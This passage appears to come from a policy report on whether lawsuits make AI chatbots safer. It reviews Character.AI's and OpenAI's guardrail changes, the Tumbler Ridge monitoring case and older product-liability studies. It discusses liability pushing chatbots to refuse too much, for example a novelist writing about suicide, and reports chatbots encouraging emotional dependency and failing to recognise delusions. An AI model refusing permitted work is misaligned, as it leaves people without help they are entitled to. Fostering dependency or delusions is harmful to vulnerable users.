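Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. On 23 October, the company announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide-prevention line if they used words related to suicide or self-harm. It also promised stricter filtering for minors, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Some of this work probably began before the suit, since Anderson (2024) reported in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* that the company had invested significantly in safety over the previous six months.

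In December, Gülen (2024) reported in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* that more parents had made allegations that winter and that the company had announced further features within days. The largest change was a separate model for users under 18. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* described the model's guardrails as narrower and built to prevent romantic or suggestive conversations. Futurism reported that the company also promised a revised disclaimer that the chats weren't real and a notice after an hour of use.

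On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November. Until then, it would estimate users' ages from the characters they chose and limit those it judged to be under 18 to two hours, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. After the change, minors could still make images and read their old conversations. Garcia's case was still open when the company made the announcement, but the company had settled by June 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

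Character.AI does not appear to have published data on whether these features reduced self-harm. The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, reviewed the service while teenagers could still use it and found that it lacked effective guardrails, especially in voice mode. Characters similar to those the company had removed were still easy to find. The ban should work better than a filter if the company can detect minors who don't give their real age. Garcia called the company's plan for verifying age "meaningless" unless it explained how the checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

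### OpenAI before and after the Raine suit

OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions. It announced changes more often from August 2025:

- On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it also said that it was developing better ways to detect distress, and admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise delusions or emotional dependency.
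- On 26 August, the day of the suit, it published OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promised parental controls.
- On 2 September, in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised the controls within a month. It also planned to send conversations showing acute distress to slower reasoning models, which its tests had found followed safety rules more consistently.
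- On 29 September, it launched the controls, which it described in OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its announcement. A parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and a linked teenager sees less sexual and violent material. If software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent.
- On 20 January 2026, it began predicting which users are under 18 from signals such as the hours they are active and the age of the account. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), suspected minors automatically get the tighter settings.
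- On 7 May, it began to let adults name someone whom it may notify in a crisis, as it explained in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A week later it described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next.
- On 18 August, it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with these protections on by default. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists break reminders and a ban on encouraging emotional dependence among its features.

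OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that new safeguards and an updated GPT-5 had cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations on the subject found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they judged.

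OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users it claimed that August.

The biggest improvement was on conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, where an automated test rated the new GPT-5 92% compliant with OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the August version. The speed of the improvement suggests that the August version did poorly because OpenAI had not yet done the work, and a plaintiff could use it as evidence that a safer design was available. But OpenAI used its own written standards both to train the model and to grade it, which probably inflates the score, and none of these figures measures how many users were harmed.

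The later figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses during long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a 16% improvement where the danger was to someone else. It did not give the starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI gave no accuracy figure when it launched age prediction. Parental controls protect only teenagers who link their accounts to a parent's, and by February 2026 OpenAI had reported only "encouraging engagement" from families.

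### Would the companies have made these changes anyway?

OpenAI introduced break reminders before the Raine suit and said it had begun building tools for families earlier in 2025. But a company can respond to a lawsuit it expects. Garcia's case was ten months old when the Raines sued, and Judge Conway had let most of it proceed in May. So whether a change came before or after a suit doesn't settle whether liability caused it.

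OpenAI's post on the day the Raine suit was filed is some evidence that outside events hurried the company. OpenAI had planned to publish more after its next major update, but wrote that recent "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in crises had made it important to do so at once. The post shows that OpenAI announced its plans earlier than intended, but not that its engineers worked faster or chose different guardrails.

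The companies don't attribute their changes to lawsuits. Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chats to "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators, in a statement quoted by Movieguide. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". These statements are weak evidence, because a defendant has little reason to suggest that a plaintiff forced it to fix its product.

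Companies also faced pressures other than lawsuits. Earlier in 2025, Reuters had published internal documents about the behaviour of Meta's chatbot, according to Fortune's (2025) report on Character.AI's ban. In the week of the ban, senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Earlier that month, California's governor had signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its parental controls. It also developed them with Common Sense Media, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025).

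None of the changes at either company is known to be a settlement term. Lawsuits also create some of the other pressures, since reporters can interview the families who sue and legislators can describe their cases at hearings. If publicity is the main cause of the changes, larger damages would add less safety than the economic theory predicts. To separate the effect of lawsuits from that of publicity, a researcher would need to compare these companies with similar ones that received the same attention but weren't sued.

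In one case, OpenAI changed its practice before anyone sued. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Canadian ministers summoned the company, and the justice minister threatened legislation.

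On 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the ministers about OpenAI's procedures. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, the company said that under its new rules it would refer an account like the shooter's to the police. Fortune (2026) reported that the first lawsuit over the shooting came on 9 March.

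This sequence makes political pressure a likelier cause of the rule change than litigation, though OpenAI's lawyers must have expected to be sued. The timing of the change is also unclear, because the company said it had refined the rules over several months but did not tell Global News exactly when they took effect.

### Disclaimers, refusals and withdrawn features

Even if lawsuits change chatbots, they may encourage the wrong changes. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) urged courts and policymakers to consider which technical designs their decisions would encourage. They found that a provider's legal position can depend on details such as whether a chatbot composes its answers or only quotes a source. A rule that protected quotation, for example, could favour a chatbot that copied a dangerous passage from a website over one that composed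 a safer answer. They opposed both broad immunity and broad liability, and wanted the law to encourage investment in specific mechanisms that make models safer.

A disclaimer is an easy way to improve a provider's legal position without changing the model. A notice that a character isn't real might help defeat a claim about inadequate warnings, even if the character goes on encouraging a teenager to depend on it. Character.AI revised its disclaimer after the first suits, but it also built a separate model for minors and later ended their open-ended chats. ChatGPT for Teens reminds users that they are talking to an AI, but OpenAI also instructs the model not to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Both companies made more substantial changes alongside their disclaimers, but both also faced unusually prominent lawsuits. A provider with less to fear from lawsuits might still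 add only a disclaimer.

Liability could also make chatbots refuse too much. OpenAI tested whether its safety summaries had this effect and found that, in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. But this test would probably miss the people most likely to suffer from extra caution, such as a novelist writing about suicide.

Age prediction burdens some adults. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the teenage settings, and an adult has to verify their age with a selfie to remove them. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If it wrongly restricted 1% of them, 9 million adults would have to choose between using a more limited chatbot and giving a photograph to a verification company.

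Character.AI's ban is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a feature. It's unclear whether society lost by it, because nobody seems to have measured how many teenagers found the characters helpful or how many moved to a less careful service.

Some plaintiffs would welcome more companies withdrawing their chatbots from minors. In October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. His father asked, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" in a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations that filed the suit. OpenAI had chosen to keep serving teenagers with a restricted product that includes homework help. Companies respond differently to legal pressure, probably because a general assistant has more uses for a teenager than a romantic character does.

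### What settlements keep from other companies

A lawsuit can reveal which guardrail failed, but a settlement can end the case before the public finds out. Because Garcia's case settled, no jury examined Character.AI's design. Each side may have had good reasons to settle, such as sparing a family a trial, but other providers lost a chance to learn from the evidence.

A court can force a company to disclose more while a case continues. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret and set their release for 8 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but Corley replied that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She let the parties withhold conversations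 about making weapons and explosives, as the plaintiffs had requested. Some secrecy is sensible because publishing chatbot output that a guardrail failed to block can spread the information further.

### When monitoring creates evidence against the provider

A provider that monitors conversations learns of dangers that it can later be sued for ignoring, so the worry that negligence liability discourages companies from recording their risks applies to monitoring too. OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case that it could not have known the gunman's plans, but that argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge.

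OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police (The Next Web, 2026). The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

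Thirty people who were at the school sued in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's public relations executives overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part in the decision. Without monitoring, there would have been no warning to overrule and the plaintiffs would have had much less to cite, so a cynical provider might conclude that monitoring increases its legal risk.

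The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should pay because it knew about the risk. Families who sued in April accused it of "ignoring the warnings of their own safety team", in a complaint quoted by Futurism. On this view, monitoring gave the company a chance to prevent the deaths, and its failure to act on an obvious risk is evidence of negligence. Excusing that failure in order to encourage monitoring would make little sense, because detecting a threat protects nobody unless someone acts on it.

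Refusing to monitor users might not protect a provider either. In the Florida case, Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI partly for failing to detect the danger. If courts accept that a careful provider would monitor for violent plans, one that stopped would be negligent for not monitoring rather than for ignoring what it found. Providers have a strong incentive to stop monitoring only if courts punish them for ignoring what they find but not for failing to search.

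Reporting too readily would also do harm, because police who arrive unannounced could distress a young person. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs, recounts this concern. In August 2025, OpenAI said it "may" refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm, for privacy reasons. By April 2026, after the first Tumbler Ridge suit, OpenAI said more firmly that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting the account, according to Michigan Public (2026). In July, OpenAI also began to alert parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity.

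The company still largely sets these rules itself. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC points out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what a provider must do when it detects alarming behaviour. British Columbia is seeking an answer in court with a lawsuit, filed in September 2026, that asks for damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

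OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. It also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). Either side could cite these figures in its favor, like the referrals in the Raine case.

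If the court accepts OpenAI's argument about duty, a provider could monitor without fear of being sued for failing to warn, but it would also have less reason to act on what it found. If the court instead imposes a duty only on providers whose staff know of a threat, it would encourage providers to report known threats but might discourage them from looking for others. A duty to monitor with reasonable care would avoid that problem, but a court would then have to decide how much surveillance of ordinary users is reasonable.

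## Did products become safer as product liability expanded?

Lawsuits over chatbots are too recent to show how liability affects safety over decades, but older products have a longer record. From the 1960s to the 1980s, American courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers, and researchers later checked whether accidents fell faster as a result. They found no measurable improvement for cars, small aircraft or a childhood vaccine. Legal scholars disagree about how much this proves, partly because none of the studies compared liability with no liability.

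### What the researchers compared

Before the 1960s, someone injured by a product usually had to prove that its maker had been careless, had broken a promise about the product or had lied. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) traces the change to a 1963 decision by California's Supreme Court and a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the new rule, a consumer could win by proving that the product was defective, even if the maker had not been careless.

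Lawsuits became much more common in the following decades, so researchers could roughly test whether the threat of damages makes manufacturers more careful. If it does, accident rates should have fallen faster as the threat grew. The test is rough because other things changed in the same years, such as Congress creating a federal agency for consumer product safety in 1972.

Also in 2010, law and economics professors Polinsky and Shavell brought together the main statistical studies in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They used the studies to question whether product liability is worth its cost.

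In the broadest study, George Priest compared national accident statistics from the 1970s and 1980s with the growth of product liability and found no discernible effect. But the statistics included many accidents that had nothing to do with faulty products. If defective products caused 5% of accidents in the home and liability prevented a fifth of those, total home accidents would fall by only 1%, which ordinary yearly variation could hide. Priest's figures are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they can't rule out a small one.

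### Small aircraft

Studies of a single industry avoid some of this problem. Robert Martin and Andrew Craig separately studied general aviation, which covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that don't fly scheduled airline routes. According to Martin, the industry's cost of defending and paying liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Craig calculated that liability costs per death rose from about $17,000 in 1977 to about $223,600 in 1985.

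Martin used regression analysis to estimate the trend in fatal accident rates. The rate fell sharply from 1950 to 1969, before aircraft manufacturers faced strict liability, and much more slowly from 1970 to 1989, after they did. Craig and Martin both concluded that the extra liability had not made flying safer. Martin was not neutral, having represented the manufacturer Beech Aircraft at a 1987 Senate hearing on the industry's liability.

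The slower fall does not prove that liability made flying more dangerous. The easiest improvements usually come first, and a rate that halves every 20 years falls from 8 to 4 and then only from 4 to 2. Still, liability could have done some harm by making new aircraft more expensive. Manufacturers sold 17,811 new aircraft in 1978 and 1,143 a decade later. They attributed the drop to price rises caused by liability, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Cessna suspended production of most of its small aircraft in 1986. In a study that Polinsky and Shavell cite, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that strict liability had raised the accident rate because fewer people bought new aircraft and more flew older, more dangerous ones.

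Parts suppliers also faced claims. *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation* (Sontag, 1994) described Unison Industries, which made ignition systems for aircraft from two-seaters to Boeing 747s. Its liability exposure was greatest in general aviation, even though its customers included almost every airline.

### Cars and the Ford Pinto

John Graham used two methods to study cars. He used a regression to test whether road deaths between 1950 and 1988 fell as product liability grew. More liability was associated with slightly more deaths, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Graham concluded that any benefit was too small to detect in national data.

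The regression had weak data on liability. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, Graham counted only reported court cases in a legal database, and only those about how well cars protect people in a crash. More deaths can also lead to more lawsuits, so the years with the most litigation might be those with the most injured people, which could hide a real benefit from liability.

Graham also traced the history of five safety problems: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. For each, he asked whether liability had been necessary for the improvement, sufficient for it, a contributing cause, or insignificant.

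The Ford Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a collision. After wide publicity, the federal car safety regulator opened an investigation and introduced a stricter standard in 1977. Ford also modified older Pintos that the standard did not cover, even though plaintiffs might have treated the modification as an admission of guilt. This suggests that Ford was worried about more than lawsuits.

Graham judged that the improvements in all five cases would eventually have happened without liability, but he thought liability had contributed to some and made some happen sooner. The timing matters a great deal because fixing a fuel tank two years earlier can save people who would otherwise have burned to death. Graham's judgement also depends on imagining what Ford would have done without the lawsuits, which is as difficult as working out why OpenAI introduced parental controls.

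### A vaccine that did not change

Richard Manning studied the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT) vaccine. Its makers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, while the vaccine remained essentially the same.

Liability raised the price of the vaccine against diphtheria and pertussis twentyfold. Manning estimated that more than a million fewer preschool children received the vaccine as a result. Legal costs came to about $5 for every $1 that victims received. If these estimates are right, liability made children less safe, since both diseases spread from child to child.

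The result is evidence against liability, but it provides little evidence about firms that could improve their products and choose not to. A manufacturer that can't find a safer design can reduce its legal costs in only a few ways, such as charging more or leaving the market. Chatbot providers could respond the same way if courts made them pay for harms that no available guardrail would prevent, as in the Tsoy model's case of unavoidable accident costs.

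### Why more liability might add little

Polinsky and Shavell explain these results by noting that manufacturers already had other reasons to be careful. Customers can stop buying a product they consider unsafe. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an outbreak of *E. coli*, and Audi's car sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration. Customers also value safety, which is why Volvo can charge more for its cars.

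These examples also show the argument's limits, because customers reacted strongly to dangers that the manufacturers had not clearly caused. Someone had deliberately contaminated the Tylenol, and a government study later blamed drivers for the Audi problem. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the market works badly when harm is small, rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace to a product.

Regulation also gives companies a reason to make products safer. The Food and Drug Administration requires trials of a new drug's safety and effectiveness before the drug goes on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration sets standards for the design, manufacture and maintenance of aircraft. Liability improves safety only if it leads a company to take precautions that its customers and regulators would not have made it take anyway.

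Polinsky and Shavell expect the extra benefit of liability to be smallest for widely sold products. Journalists and regulators pay more attention to a product that millions of people use, and its manufacturer has more sales to lose. A fault in a small local company's heater might never reach the news, so liability adds more there.

### What it costs to move a dollar

Product liability is also an expensive way to compensate people. In a national survey of tort costs, the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin found that victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid, and the rest went to lawyers and administration. Other estimates of the victims' share range from 37 cents in asbestos cases to 57 cents in a study of Texas. Beech spent $18 million on insurance and defence against product claims from 1971 to 1976, but only about $3 million went to the people who sued.

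In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell compared this to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn. The figures may overstate what victims keep, because health insurers that paid their medical bills can often reclaim money from the settlement.

Liability can be worth its high cost if it prevents enough harm. In the earlier example of four guardrails, strict liability leads the provider to install the strong ones, which cuts the total cost to society from $20 million to $11 million. If getting the remaining $5 million in damages to victims costs another $5 million, the total is $16 million, still less than $20 million. But if customers and regulators had already persuaded the provider to install the strong guardrails, liability would raise the total from $11 million to $16 million without preventing any harm. Polinsky and Shavell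 think many widely sold products are in this position.

Polinsky and Shavell also consider compensation for victims as a possible benefit of liability. About 85% of Americans had health insurance when they wrote, so many victims would have received some money anyway. About half of all tort payments are for pain, grief and other nonmonetary losses, which they argue people don't want to insure against. Few parents, for example, buy a policy that would pay them if their child died, yet they pay for something similar through higher product prices.

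This argument covers damages for grief only as insurance. They also deter harm, and they may be most of a provider's liability when a teenager dies, since a fifteen-year-old usually has no income or dependants. Without them, a provider would pay less for a child's death than for most other harms a chatbot could cause.

Liability can also improve people's choices by making dangerous products more expensive. If a product costs $10 to make and causes an average of $1 of harm, buyers who don't know about the harm will buy too much of it at $10. With liability, its price rises to $11. But if the manufacturer and the buyer each also expect 40 cents in legal costs, the real price becomes $11.80, and someone who values the product at $11.50 won't buy it, even though that is more than the $11 it costs in production and harm. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that legal costs distort purchases more than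 the price signal improves them, unless buyers underestimate the risk by more than half or think it is more than twice as large as it is.

They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products whose markets and regulation are effective. Their argument assumes that courts apply the law correctly, so it doesn't depend on biased juries or excessive awards. They suggest that courts give more weight to what buyers know about a risk, how strictly the government regulates the product and whether victims are likely to have insurance. They also suggest that legislatures could limit or remove liability in some industries, but they don't call for immediate abolition.

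### When the victim is not a customer

Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for people who never bought the product. A restaurant loses business if its pizza gives customers food poisoning, but people will probably keep buying the pizza if its delivery van hits a pedestrian. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next, although the spill was one of the worst environmental accidents in North American history.

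Prices also matter more in these cases, because a customer who knows that a pizza might make them ill can take that into account but has little reason to consider a stranger's broken leg. Liability adds the cost of the injury to the price of the pizza, so customers pay more for dangerous delivery.

Legal expenses are just as high when a product harms a stranger as when it harms a customer, and regulation can reduce the need for liability in both cases. But when the victim is a stranger, the threat of lost sales may not make the company careful. Such victims include pensioners who lose their savings to a scam written by a chatbot, and people whom a user attacks after a chatbot encourages his delusions.

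### Do the studies test the right thing?

Goldberg and Zipursky objected that the studies do not support such a broad conclusion. Makers of aircraft, cars and vaccines were already liable for negligence before the 1960s, so the studies test whether stricter liability made products safer than negligence liability had. None of them shows how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all.

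In the example of four guardrails, expected harm is $5 million under both negligence and strict liability, and would be $20 million with no liability. A researcher who studied a change from negligence to strict liability, or the reverse, would therefore find no improvement in safety, even though liability could be preventing $15 million of expected harm.

Polinsky and Shavell replied that if manufacturers respond to liability, they should also have responded to strict liability. Suppose that cooling glass bottles more slowly makes them less likely to crack, but a court doesn't know this. A bottler could then skip the slower cooling without being found negligent. Under strict liability for defects, it would have to pay for the cracked bottles, so it would have a reason to slow the cooling. If manufacturers had taken many such extra precautions, accidents should have fallen faster.

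This reply works only if there were many useful precautions left to take, and negligence law, customers and regulators might already have produced most of them. However, besides the change in the rule, claims became far more common, and the cost to aircraft makers rose almost ninefold. If many victims had previously gone unpaid, that increase should have led to more care even without a new rule. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that adding a lot of liability may bring little extra safety in an industry that already has some liability and strict regulation, but they are poor evidence about introducing liability where there was hardly any. Later studies of small aircraft, after Congress reduced manufacturers' liability in 1994, are slightly more relevant to that question.

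### Unusual products and hidden effects

Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that aircraft and vaccines are a poor guide to other products. An aircraft has to stay in the air to be useful, so its maker would work hard to prevent crashes even without tort law. Biology and drug regulation limit how a vaccine maker can change its product. Toys, power tools and household appliances have more possible designs, and their buyers may pay less attention to safety.

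Polinsky and Shavell answered that aircraft makers can do plenty to improve safety, such as strengthening the structure, adding backup systems and making stalls less likely. They are right about aircraft, but their answer on vaccines is weaker. They suggest using an inactivated virus instead of a weakened one, but bacteria cause all three diseases that DPT prevents. As they also point out, vaccine makers can still take more care in manufacturing or give better warnings.

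Researchers probably chose industries that faced many lawsuits. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* lists drugs, medical devices, private aircraft, cars and cigarettes among the products most associated with liability claims. Researchers could measure a large change in liability for aircraft and cars, but results from heavily sued industries may not apply to others.

Another objection is that lawsuits help create the publicity and regulation that Polinsky and Shavell credit instead. A lawsuit can uncover documents that journalists report and regulators then act on. Without lawsuits, customers and regulators might know less and react more weakly. Publicity can also come too late. Goldberg and Zipursky note that defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

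Polinsky and Shavell had already acknowledged that lawsuits can improve safety by spreading information, but they doubted that this effect was large for widely sold products, whose faults people usually notice anyway. They added that if lawsuits did improve safety this way, accident rates should have fallen as lawsuits increased. This is a good argument for aircraft, where claims increased greatly and investigators examine every crash, but it is less convincing for products whose accidents nobody counts.

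Goldberg and Zipursky also dispute how much insurance replaces damages. They imagine a driver, Jones, whose faulty brakes cause him $100,000 in medical bills, property damage and lost earnings. Insurance pays $30,000. He settles for $60,000, of which his lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer reclaims $10,000. The $30,000 he keeps reduces his uncovered loss from $70,000 to $40,000. They also value Jones's ability to make the manufacturer answer for injuring him, which cost-benefit analysis leaves out and which a regulator's fine or a fall in sales would not give him.

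Polinsky and Shavell objected that this reply barely mentions the cost of the liability system, and that nobody can call the case for liability easy without weighing that cost. They also denied having proposed to end liability for every widely sold product. Both points are fair, but so is Goldberg and Zipursky's complaint that if several systems duplicate one another, an economist should compare their costs before deciding that liability is the one to cut.

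### What executives said

Interviews give a different picture from the accident statistics. George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983). According to Goldberg and Zipursky, Eads and Reuter found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did. But the officials often could not tell what the law required them to change. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), drawing on the same work, explains that liability requires engineers to make safe products but does not specify how to do it or how safe is safe enough.

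Polinsky and Shavell left such studies out because they don't measure accidents. They also doubted that executives' answers are reliable, citing two conflicting surveys by the Conference Board, a business research group. According to the National Academies, a survey of risk managers found that product liability had a relatively insignificant effect on American business, while a survey of 500 chief executives a year later found the opposite. The two groups' different jobs may partly explain the disagreement, but neither result shows whether products became safer.

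The interviews and the accident statistics can both be right. A company may change its designs because of lawsuits without preventing many injuries, especially if it has to guess what a jury will want. It might add warnings that nobody reads or keep more paperwork for its lawyers. A chatbot provider could similarly add disclaimers and refuse requests unnecessarily. Court decisions would guide providers more clearly if they identified the missing guardrail, but most cases settle before a court does so. Graham proposed banning confidential settlements in car lawsuits so that buyers would learn about faults.

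### How far this applies to language models

The most popular chatbots are widely used, and journalists eagerly report their failures, so on Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, their providers have a lot to lose from a reputation for harming people. This pressure should work better for sudden, obvious failures than for slow harms, such as a delusion that a chatbot encourages over several weeks. A pilot also has a much stronger reason to study an aircraft's safety record than a teenager has to study a chatbot's. And when a chatbot is free, users can't learn about its risk from its price.

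Regulation differs even more. Aircraft makers need government approval for their designs, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aircraft accident. Few places regulate chatbots' role in self-harm or fraud in a comparable way, though some have narrower rules, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for suicidal users. Liability is less likely to duplicate regulation where regulation is light, so the case for adding liability to protect users will weaken if governments introduce strict safety mandates for chatbots.

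Unlike the DPT manufacturers, providers also have many ways to make their products safer and can change them quickly. OpenAI's own tests showed large improvements within a few months in how its model responded to signs of psychosis. This makes liability more likely to improve guardrails instead of only raising prices, at least for harms that providers know how to reduce.

Software developers have long had little liability, so making providers liable would be closer to introducing liability than to replacing negligence with a stricter rule. The studies of cars, aircraft and vaccines found no measurable effect, but they don't cover that change. They are therefore weaker evidence against introducing liability for chatbots than against adding strict liability once negligence claims are common.

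The case for liability is strongest when the people harmed aren't customers, because a provider's fear of losing sales doesn't protect them. This holds only if someone can trace the harm to a provider.

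## What happened where liability was cut, capped or backed by insurance?

The studies of cars, aircraft and vaccines followed whole industries over decades in which much else changed. Researchers get better evidence when a law changes liability for some firms but not others, because they can compare the two groups over the same years. If accidents fall by 15% among aircraft that a law covers and by 5% among those it doesn't, the law may account for the extra 10 percentage points. This comparison works only if accidents in both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

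The results differed by industry. Owners of small aircraft became more careful after they lost the right to sue the manufacturer, but factories polluted more after their parent companies gained protection from cleanup costs. The effect seems to depend largely on who could have prevented the harm and what other reasons they had to do so.

### When the user can also take care

Many accidents depend on how careful both the manufacturer and the user are. Suppose an aircraft crash would cost $1 million, of which the manufacturer has to pay 60% and the owner bears the rest. An inspection that lowers the chance of a crash by one in 1,000 prevents $1,000 of expected harm but saves the owner only $400, so the owner has no financial reason to pay $500 for it. A stronger part with the same effect saves the manufacturer only $600, so the manufacturer leaves it out if it costs $700. No matter how the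 law divides the loss, at least one of them has too little reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Courts can reduce it by awarding less to victims who were careless.

In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this law to study owners' behaviour separately from manufacturers', since a manufacturer can't redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago. In a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, they compared those over and under 18 years old, before and after the law, controlling for each aircraft's model, age and year of construction.

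An aircraft's chance of having an accident in a given year fell by about 11% when its manufacturer stopped being liable. The fall was almost the same for aircraft that turned 18 in the years after the law. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no effect, which suggests that turning 18 did not itself make aircraft safer. The published version of the study raised the estimate to 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

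Owners seem to have retired some older aircraft and flown much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok studied other precautions using accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, because careless pilots should not be greatly overrepresented in them. After the law, pilots in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the aircraft inspected in the previous year.

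The main doubt is how much harm these precautions prevented. When Helland and Tabarrok separated accidents by severity, only minor ones fell, and these were 12% of the total. That makes sense, since a pilot who might die in a crash has a strong reason to avoid it whoever pays the damages. But this finding undermines their estimate that the law saved about 58 lives a year, because they assumed that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. They also counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so part of the improvement may be due to less flying.

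The study does not show what manufacturers would do without liability, because they designed the older aircraft while still liable and remained liable for new aircraft for 18 years. Helland and Tabarrok also warned against applying the result too widely, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

Some language model users are in a similar position to pilots. An engineering firm can check a chatbot's calculations, and in De Chiara and colleagues' example the firm did so only when it was liable for mistakes. But a fifteen-year-old in despair can't be expected to inspect the product, and a man with a delusion may be unable to recognise the danger. The aircraft result therefore supports leaving some of the loss with professional users, but it is a poor reason to do the same with vulnerable ones.

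### When liability keeps old products in use

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blamed liability for the collapse in sales of new small aircraft. The fleet aged as a result, and they estimated that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose home-built aircraft, which crash more often.

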